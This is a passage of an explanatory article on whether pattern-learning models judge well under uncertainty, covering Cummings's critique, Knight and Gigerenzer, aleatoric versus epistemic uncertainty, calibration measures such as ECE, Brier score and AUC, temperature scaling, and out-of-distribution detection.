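# Judgement under uncertainty in pattern-learning models, and whether they know how reliable their estimates are

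## What the dispute is about

A pattern-learning model is a computer program that learns patterns from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Examples include image classifiers (which label pictures), the language models behind chatbots, and much of the software that steers self-driving cars. These models are now used to read medical scans, answer patients' questions and drive passengers through cities, often with incomplete information. Researchers disagree about whether the models can make sound decisions in those conditions, and whether they can tell when their own estimates are too unreliable to act on.

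### From examples to a probability

Training starts with pairs of inputs and right answers, such as a photograph and the label "cat". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard procedure, in which a learning algorithm searches a large family of functions from inputs to answers for one that makes the average error on the training pairs as small as possible. In a typical classifier, the function computes a score for every label, and a last step turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers read those numbers as probabilities.

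A model's error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right label. The error is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Confident wrong answers therefore produce large errors, and over many examples a model minimizes its average error by giving each label a probability equal to how often it occurs in similar cases. A language model learns in the same way, but predicts the next fragment of text instead of a label.

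That reasoning covers the training examples, but as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, low error on those examples is only an estimate of the error on new cases. A model can also report high certainty when it is plainly wrong. Their paper shows two test pictures that an image network mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 87.63%.

### Estimating, doubting and acting

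"Judgement" covers at least three abilities: making a good estimate, knowing how reliable it is, and choosing a good action given both. A model can have one without the others.

Imagine a program that reads chest X-rays and estimates that one patient has a 15% chance of pneumonia. The estimate is good if about 15% of patients with similar X-rays have pneumonia. Its reliability is a separate question, because it might be based on ten thousand similar X-rays or on three. Someone must then decide whether to treat the patient. If missing a case of pneumonia does nine times as much harm as giving unnecessary antibiotics, treatment is the better choice whenever the probability is above 10%, so this patient should be treated despite probably not having pneumonia. A program with excellent probabilities would still decide badly if it recommended treatment only above 50%.

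In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight observed that a businessman forms one opinion about how a venture will turn out and a second about how far to trust the first, and that his action depends on both. Knight was arguing against the economist Irving Fisher, who held that there is only one estimate, the felt probability itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a similar modern argument, common among Bayesians, that an agent who must choose now can work with a single probability, wherever the doubt comes from. They answer that agents often need not choose now, because they can refuse, wait, or look for more information. The X-ray program with three similar pictures behind its 15% should probably ask for another test, but the 15% alone gives it no reason to.

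### Cummings's argument

Missy Cummings directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she drew five lessons from her work as senior safety adviser to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The third is "Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty". She argues that language models and driving software both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering input. Her examples include IBM's Watson, a quiz-winning program once expected to transform medicine, and a Cruise robotaxi that stopped mid-turn in the path of an oncoming car.

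She makes three claims that researchers can test separately. The first is that the models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information". The second is that they cannot work out whether their estimates are good enough to use. The third is that neural networks struggle with even basic operations "when the world does not match their training data".

Cummings gives her reasons in an earlier article, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), which starts from a distinction in cognitive science. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory information, and top-down reasoning fills the gaps from experience and expectation. Drivers use top-down reasoning to infer where a lane marking runs under snow, or to recognize a stop sign half hidden by a branch. Cummings argues that learned models have only bottom-up reasoning, and that they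 cannot fill gaps in their input because they detect patterns without any sense of cause. She grants that they do well at low-uncertainty skills such as keeping in lane, provided the sensors work. Engineers usually reply that the models need more training pictures of half-hidden signs, but she questions how much of this patching is practical, or even possible.

The premise fits the image classifiers of 2021 better than it fits language models, which are trained to predict text they have not yet seen. Language models certainly fill gaps, but tests have to measure whether they fill them well and refrain from guessing when they should.

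A run of crashes shows that such failures happen, but it does not show how often, and it does not justify Cummings's word "cannot". Her fifth lesson is also hard to reconcile with the self-assessment claim. She writes there that designers made self-driving cars stop when they can no longer resolve uncertainty, and calls this an important safety feature. A car that stops for that reason has some working signal, however crude, of its own uncertainty. Her objection there is to the action chosen, because the stopped car blocks the street.

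She has not publicly withdrawn the three claims since, and she does not discuss them in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published on 9 September 2026. There she stresses that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", so the same question can get different answers, and she thinks that medicine, transport and defence underrate the resulting errors. This concern is separate from the three claims. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because the software picks each fragment of text at random according to the model's probabilities. An operator can turn off this random selection, and the model may then give the same wrong answer every time.

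### Risk, reckoning and stable worlds

Three older or broader arguments underlie the suspicion that a probability is the wrong tool. Knight's is the best known. He reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can assemble a group of similar cases, such as a manufacturer's decision about whether to enlarge his works. Knight thought it made no sense to ask how often such a decision goes wrong, because there are too few others like it. Pattern-learning models depend on groups of similar cases, and the worry is that one of them would produce a percentage for the manufacturer as readily as for a fire insurer.

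Critics should be careful with Knight, though, because he thought the border between the two categories was a matter of degree, and doubted that a judgement ever has no basis of comparison. He also noticed that another way to form a group is to collect one person's past decisions in all sorts of situations and see how often that person was right. People do the same with a model when they score it on thousands of varied questions.

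Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, draws a different line in *Reckoning and Judgment*. He uses "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and "judgement" for dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation in which someone exercises it. He argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes near judgement. The opening of his book on the subject, quoted in Information Research (2019), extends this claim to deep learning and its proposed successors. Smith's position is coherent, but it supports Cummings less than it seems to. By his definition, a model that always handed a case to a doctor when it should would still be only a superb reckoner, so no test score could refute or confirm his position.

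The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, stated in *Psychological AI* (2023), is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. Influenza, unlike chess, is not stable, and his main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from search queries. Google's engineers searched through 50 million queries, chose 45 variables and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. When swine flu arrived out of season in the spring of 2009, the system's estimates were too low for months. The engineers increased the number of variables to about 160, and the estimates were then too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A rule that repeated the most recent week's figure had an average error of 9% between 2007 and 2015, against 20% for Google's system.

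The result is good but narrow. The winner was also an algorithm based on past data, so the case compares a simple method with a complicated one and doesn't test human judgement. In a later forecasting contest that Gigerenzer describes, none of the more complex models beat the simple rule at one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three to four weeks. The argument could also be circular, because unless someone can say in advance which worlds are stable, any success of a learned model can be explained by calling its world stable.

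### Judgement as performance

On the opposing view, judgement is whatever produces good decisions, and we can find out whether a system has it by counting how often its decisions are good. Hospitals and airlines assess surgeons and pilots by their training, tests and records, not by inspecting their deliberations. Knight himself says that tabulating results is generally the only way to determine the value of an estimate. Some researchers who hold this view accept much of the critics' diagnosis and treat it as an engineering problem. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) says that most machine learning models of the time could not distinguish what they knew from what they did not, and presents a training method that makes agents respond to ambiguity.

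Gigerenzer identifies a weakness in counting good decisions. Most tests draw their cases from the same population as the training data. He calls this out-of-sample prediction and says that it creates a small, closed world. Predicting what happens after the population has changed is harder. A record of good decisions is therefore an answer to the critics only to the extent that the test cases differed from the training cases in the ways that real-world cases will. Testers can try to meet this requirement, and it gives no reason to think that performance is the wrong thing to test.

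### Two kinds of uncertainty

More information can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of each. Before a fair coin lands, even the best possible model can do no better than fifty-fifty, regardless of how many past tosses it was trained on. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it remains however much training data the model has, because the input does not determine the answer. Someone who speaks no Swahili is equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary. This uncertainty is called epistemic, because it comes from what the learner has not learned. It makes sense to look up the word or ask someone, whereas with the coin one can only weigh the stakes and bet.

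The distinction is less firm than the examples suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that full knowledge of the coin's physical state would make the toss partly predictable, so the classification depends on the analyst's choice of model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that the standard definitions contradict one another. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, one on which the answer is certainly yes and one on which it is certainly no. One school considers its epistemic uncertainty maximal because the two candidates disagree completely, while another considers it close to zero because only two candidates remain. Kirchhof and colleagues add that in conversation a vague question looks irreducibly ambiguous until the model asks what the user meant.

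Young's recent preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), bears directly on the unfamiliar-world claim because it disputes the common assumption that more training data always shrinks epistemic uncertainty. In his construction, every training case comes from one region, where the answers are fair coin flips, but the question comes from a second region, where a hidden switch fixes the answer. A million more cases from the first region leave the odds on that question at fifty-fifty, while a single observation from the second settles it. Young proves that such situations can exist but does not estimate how common they are. His result still clarifies the exchange between Cummings and the engineers who want more pictures of stop signs, since more data helps if it comes from the right place, and someone has to know where that is.

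### What would count as evidence

The three claims mean little without a comparison to people, who are often overconfident too. When psychologists ask people to answer questions and give their certainty as a percentage, most claim more certainty than their results justify, and practice with feedback only partly corrects this. Knight thought people's confidence in their judgements was largely independent of how good those judgements were. A model should therefore be compared with real drivers or doctors on the same cases, with their mistakes counted, rather than with the driver who correctly infers a lane marking under snow.

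Researchers can test the missing-information claim by removing the decisive fact from a case and checking whether the model gives a more cautious estimate or asks for the fact. The claim gains support if the model answers as firmly as before where skilled people hesitate. It loses support if the model's decisions get worse no faster than theirs as evidence is removed.

The strong form of the self-assessment claim, that models cannot assess their estimates at all, is easy to refute. It implies that their confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so any consistent gap counts against it. A weaker form, compatible with such a gap, is that the signal exists but is too poor to use. Evidence against this form would be either that stated percentages match the actual rate of right answers (a property called calibration), or that a confidence cut-off removes enough errors for the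 job at hand while leaving the model enough cases to be useful.

Testing the unfamiliar-world claim requires measuring how far accuracy falls on cases that differ from the training data, and whether confidence falls with it. If a model becomes less accurate but its confidence stays high, that supports Cummings's claim. It counts against her claim if the model stays accurate, or if it becomes less accurate but flags the cases it is likely to get wrong, since a person can then take those over. Testers can try only the changes they have thought of. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary that nobody expects them, and hesitated to call a failure to foresee them an error of judgement.

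## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Weather forecasters checked their calibration long before image classifiers existed, for example by checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days when they had given a 30% chance of rain. The statistician Philip Dawid reported in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated on the whole. Researchers now apply the same test to pattern-learning models, using a model's confidence that its answer is right in place of the chance of rain.

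### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration with one equation:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The left side is the probability that an answer is right, given that the model's confidence in it is p. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few answers share the same value. Testers therefore group the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin, they calculate the average confidence and the share of answers that were right.

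A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model produces points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

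ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that were right, and cₖ is their average confidence.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions and each gets 140 right. Model A gives 100 of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 of them right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. Model B gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Model A's calibration error is ½ · |0.8 − 0.9| + ½ · |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05, and Model B's is |0.7 − 0.7| = 0.

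Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Dawid pointed out the same problem in weather forecasting, where someone who forecast the long-run frequency of rain every day would also be well calibrated.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Model B lacks discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a tester picks a confidence cut-off and calculates the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it. The tester repeats this for every possible cut-off and plots the first share against the second.

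The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5. With a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9, 57% of model A's right answers and 33% of its wrong ones lie above the cut-off, and its area is 0.62. Model B's area is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

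AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error does not. But AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure whether they match accuracy. A model with a confidence of 0.51 on all its right answers and 0.50 on all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUC and terrible calibration.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that reflects both properties. In its simplest form it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result:

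Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. Model A scores 0.205 and model B scores 0.21, so model A does slightly better despite its overconfidence.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected Brier score for reporting p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.7. Without the squares, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p. This is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.3 for claiming certainty, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. The logarithmic error that most classifiers minimize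 in training is also a proper scoring rule. Calibration error is not, because a forecaster who could tell easy questions from hard ones, and got 70% right overall, would lose nothing by reporting 0.7 for every question.

If all the answers in a bin share the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / n)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. The second, resolution, measures how far each bin's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy ā. High resolution lowers the score. The last part, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy. The table shows both models and a version of model A with its 0.9 lowered to 0.8.

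| | Model A | Model A, corrected | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The correction removes model A's calibration error without changing its resolution. A similar correction can't fix model B's lack of resolution, because replacing 0.7 with another number would still give all 200 answers the same confidence. Poor calibration is therefore usually easier to fix than poor resolution.

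### The overconfidence of 2017

A model that minimizes a proper scoring rule should end up calibrated, at least if it has unlimited data and is flexible enough. A 2005 study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-way classification tasks. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the larger networks of 2017. Across 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews, calibration error was typically between 4% and 10%.

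The worst-calibrated model was a 110-layer network tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Its calibration error was 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. LeNet, a much smaller design from the 1990s, had a calibration error of 4.85% on the same pictures, although it classified fewer of them correctly.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a large network eventually labels almost all its training pictures correctly, and can then reduce its training error further only by pushing its probabilities towards 100%. That extra certainty is not justified on new pictures. During one training run, the share of test pictures the network got wrong fell from 29% to 27%, while its logarithmic error on them got worse. Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, but they did not claim to have proved the cause. Memorization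 is probably not the only cause of overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a far simpler method, is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters.

The remedy was surprisingly simple. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's score for each label k, written zₖ, by the same number T, the temperature, before the scores become probabilities:

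probability of label k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one moves them closer together. Engineers choose T by minimizing the log loss on labelled cases kept out of training. Changing T doesn't change which label scores highest, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

This single number reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it reduced a 152-layer network's error from 5.48% to 1.86%. A correction with thousands of parameters raised the CIFAR-100 network's error to 25.49% because it overfitted the small set of held-out cases. Temperature scaling failed only on a set of Reuters news articles, where the error was already below 1%.

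However, a single temperature cannot fix every pattern of error. Suppose each of model A's questions has two possible answers. A temperature of about 1.6 would lower its 0.9 confidence to the correct 0.8, but it would also lower its 0.6 confidence, which was already correct, to 0.56. The calibration error would fall from 0.05 to about 0.02.

These results count against the claim that models cannot assess their estimates at all. If the networks' confidence had been noise, dividing the scores by a constant could only have made them as uninformative as model B. Instead, the corrected networks' accuracy rose with their confidence and matched it almost exactly. But engineers, not the networks themselves, discovered the overconfidence by using cases with known answers.

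Dawid's 1982 paper shows that knowing how reliable one's own probabilities are is harder than it looks. He considered a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory that rational beliefs need only obey those laws, since no realistic forecaster would be so sure. The theorem does not apply directly to an ordinary image classifier, which does not learn from each outcome, but it suggests that even consistent probabilities need to be checked against results, whether they come from people or machines.

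### Newer image models

Guo and colleagues' paper left the impression that networks would become more overconfident as they grew larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Some of the newest models, notably Vision Transformers, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Vision Transformers process a picture as a sequence of patches, while older networks mostly use convolution, which scans a picture for small local patterns. Within most families, the larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated, but also more accurate.

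The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million pictures. More data made the networks more accurate, but their calibration errors after temperature scaling were nearly the same, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three more recent models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 compared with 0.038). After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower calibration error, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. The study did not isolate the cause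 of the underconfidence, which could lie in the networks' design, training data or training methods.

The ranking changed again on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. The convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four image sets. Correction methods worked about as well on the skin photographs as on everyday photographs, but less well on the other three sets. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on ImageNet will be well calibrated on its own scans, and needs to measure calibration there.

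Overconfidence also persists in recent models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of models that answer written questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident, and larger ones were no less so. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that estimate the 3D shape of a scene and attach a confidence to each pixel. For all seven, the confidence values were useful for ranking errors within a picture. But the models were overconfident wherever the researchers had true measurements for comparison, most of all where confidence was highest.

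Across these studies, a model's confidence usually carries some information about its errors, but users need to check whether confidence levels match accuracy for each model and each use. Modern networks are not always overconfident, and greater accuracy does not by itself ensure good calibration.

### Bins and answer keys

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they measure calibration, since wide bins can hide errors. If model A had got 70 right at 0.6 confidence instead of 60, it would be underconfident by 0.1 on that half of its answers and overconfident by 0.1 on the other half. Two bins would show a calibration error of 0.1, but a single bin would show no error, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75.

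Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because accuracy in a bin with few answers varies by chance. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but if each of its answers has its own bin, accuracy in each bin is either 1 or 0. The gap is then either 0.3 or 0.7, and the calibration error is 0.42.

Minderer and colleagues found that, within one family of networks, calibration error either rose or fell as accuracy improved, depending only on the number of bins. Chance adds less to the measured error of more accurate models, so narrow bins tend to make them look better calibrated by comparison. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of answers, so their figures are not directly comparable. Minderer and colleagues also compared the model families using the Brier score and the logarithmic error, which need no bins, and both gave largely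 the same picture.

All of these measures also need an answer key. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard correction methods assume each case has one certain label, but in medicine that label is often an expert's opinion. For example, seven out of ten specialists might see a tumour on each of a set of scans, while the answer key records only the majority view. A model that reports a tumour with 100% confidence every time would then be perfectly calibrated against the key, even though three in ten specialists disagree. The paper proposes calibrating the model against the spread of expert opinions instead.

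### Groups and individual patients

Calibration is an average over a group, so a model can be well calibrated on the whole group and badly calibrated on parts of it. Suppose model B's 200 questions are diagnoses, half for adults and half for children, and it gets 80 right for the adults and 60 for the children. Its confidence of 0.7 is correct overall, but too low for the adults and too high for the children. The 3D reconstruction audit found a real case of this, in which two constants per model corrected most of the overconfidence across a dataset but were wrong for individual scenes. The audit found no way to predict the size of the errors in a scene without measurements from it.

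One remedy is to require calibration in each group separately, as many writers on the fairness of risk scores do. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) argues that this cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for every individual. A patient belongs to many groups at once, defined by traits such as age, sex and medical history, and a score can be calibrated in some of them but not others. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group. Any other predictor's mistakes can be put into a group of their own. For example, Model B's 60 wrong answers form a group in which its confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy is zero.

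That group is an unfair test, because nobody could have picked it out before knowing the answers. Dawid's 1982 theorem excludes such groups by requiring the tester to decide whether a case belongs before learning its outcome. This weakens Hu's proof as a practical objection, but her main point still holds. Even among groups a doctor can identify in advance, somebody has to decide which ones matter for a particular patient.

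A person's estimated risk depends on which group they are compared with, which philosophers and statisticians call the reference-class problem. A patient's risk of a heart attack might be 5% based on people of the same age but 12% based on smokers. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reports that valid medical risk models can give the same person very different risks because they use different risk factors.

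Some probability estimates are better than others, even when the true probability can't be measured. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that nobody can measure one person's probability of dying within a year, but anyone with enough records can measure the death rate in a large group. If a model's predictions for that group average 10% and 20% of its members die, the model is wrong about the group. Testers can repeat this check for as many groups as they have data for. Small groups are harder to check because a rare condition may supply too few cases to reveal even a large error.

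Dawid proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that any two sequences of forecasts that satisfy a strict enough calibration test must agree in the long run. Overall calibration is too weak a test to guarantee this, since model B and the corrected model A both pass it but disagree on every question. The values on which the forecasts converge depend on the information the forecasters used. Dawid therefore concluded in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that an individual's risk is always relative to a body of information, and that in general nobody can compute it exactly. A program that sees only a patient's chest X-ray might put the chance of pneumonia at 15%, while one that also has the blood tests might put it at 40%, and both could be correct given the information they used.

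## Recognising unfamiliar cases

Temperature scaling, like any correction based on held-out cases, works only if those cases resemble the ones the model is used on, and often they don't. Researchers call any difference between the training cases and the cases in use a distribution shift. For a program whose only labels are "cat" and "dog", a blurred photograph of a cat might represent a mild shift, and a photograph of an aeroplane a severe one. The best response to the aeroplane would be to report that it is unfamiliar.

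### Confidence far from the training data

An ordinary classifier trained to tell cats from dogs cannot answer "neither". Its probabilities must add up to one, so it has to divide 100% between cat and dog whatever the picture shows. An even split would signal doubt, but ordinary training does not encourage one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a program learns only the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may have some of them. The program can then confidently label the aeroplane a cat or a dog.

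*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a result about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. For almost every input, if all its numbers are multiplied by a growing factor α, the probability the network assigns to one label approaches 100%. This happens because a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. Once α is large enough, the input stays in a single region. Each score then changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the label whose score grows fastest pulls further and further ahead.

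If two labels have scores of 2α and α, the first label's probability rises from 73% at α = 1 to 99.3% at α = 5. Temperature scaling only slows this increase. With a temperature of 2, the probability reaches 99.3% at α = 10.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested networks on pictures. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new pictures from those categories, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. A network that assigned equal probability to all ten categories would have a confidence of 10%.

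Confidence fell on the unfamiliar pictures, but far too little to identify them reliably. It was higher for a familiar picture than for a house number about 85% of the time, so it carried some information about familiarity. But a cut-off low enough to accept 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Hein and colleagues then trained the network on noise as well, and rewarded it for spreading its probability evenly across the classes on those inputs. Confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26.3% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. It stayed at 76.4% on pictures from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a more thorough solution for inputs far from the training data. It adds an extra class to the network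 and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class's probability comes to dominate as inputs move further away. The guarantee does not cover unfamiliar objects that look much like familiar ones.

### Ensembles and dropout

Another remedy is to compare several networks. To build a deep ensemble, engineers train perhaps five networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting values. Training leads the networks to give similar answers on the training cases, but their answers can differ on other cases. Engineers average the networks' probabilities to get an answer, and treat disagreement as a sign that the case is unfamiliar.

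Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off some of the network's units at random at each step. Engineers normally stop using it when training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and treat the varying outputs as if they came from different networks. This avoids training and storing several networks, although each answer still takes many runs.

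Disagreement can be measured with entropy, which expresses in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

A fifty-fifty prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. The usual formula for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from what the model has not learned, is:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

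Suppose two networks estimate the chance that a picture shows a cat. If both give 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each separate prediction. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0 bits, because both predictions indicate the same ambiguity in the picture. If one network gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. That leaves about 0.71 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A user who saw only the average could not tell these two cases apart.

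The formula detects unfamiliarity only if the networks disagree, and five networks can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues also argue that with unlimited training data, every network that fits the data would give the same answers, so the measured epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a mathematical approximation of the range of networks that fit the data. As they added training data, the classifier got worse at detecting other objects, and its performance approached that of a single network.

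### Detectors that measure distance

Out-of-distribution detectors give each input a score for how unfamiliar it is, and flag it if the score passes a cut-off. The simplest ones use the classifier's own confidence and flag cases where it is low. Others examine the features, the list of numbers with which the network describes a picture just before it computes the label scores. The Mahalanobis detector, a common example, uses the training pictures to calculate the average features of each class c, written μ_c, and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary within classes. For a new picture with features h, it calculates:

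distance = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the picture's value and the nearest class average, divided by the variance. If cats average 10 on that feature with a standard deviation of 2, a picture that scores 16 is at a distance of 6² / 2² = 9 from the cats. The division matters because a difference of 6 would be unremarkable if cats varied widely.

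Detectors that rely on a network's features can fail when those features don't separate unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

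Detectors based on confidence have the same weakness, since the label scores are computed from the features. They also treat ambiguous inputs as unfamiliar. A photograph of several familiar objects, for example, can produce low confidence because more than one label fits. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with cut-offs set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, confidence-based detectors missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Larger models do better, but on hard cases performance improves slowly with size.

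One fix is to add an "anything else" label and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues did this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network correctly gave bottles and cans the new label, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach measures the wrong thing, because having low confidence or unusual features is not the same as coming from a different population. They are right about the difference, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. A blurred photograph of a cat that the model still labels correctly needs no flag, wherever it came from. A photograph of a dog is a more serious problem for a model that has no label for dogs, because the model will certainly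 mislabel it and the detector will probably not flag it.

Choosing a detector is also difficult. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network, which differed only in how engineers had trained them, using eight sets of unfamiliar pictures. No detector was best across all the versions and picture sets. On average, detection improved as the network's accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard version, then declined slightly in the most accurate versions. Some training techniques that raise accuracy also make the network represent familiar and unfamiliar pictures more similarly.

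Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that this variation is partly predictable. They made a shortlist of detectors for each new network, using only measurements of how the network arranges its training pictures. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55–80% smaller than the gap for any single detector used for every network. An engineer would still have to pick from the shortlist, so the practical gain is probably smaller.

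### Tests under distribution shift

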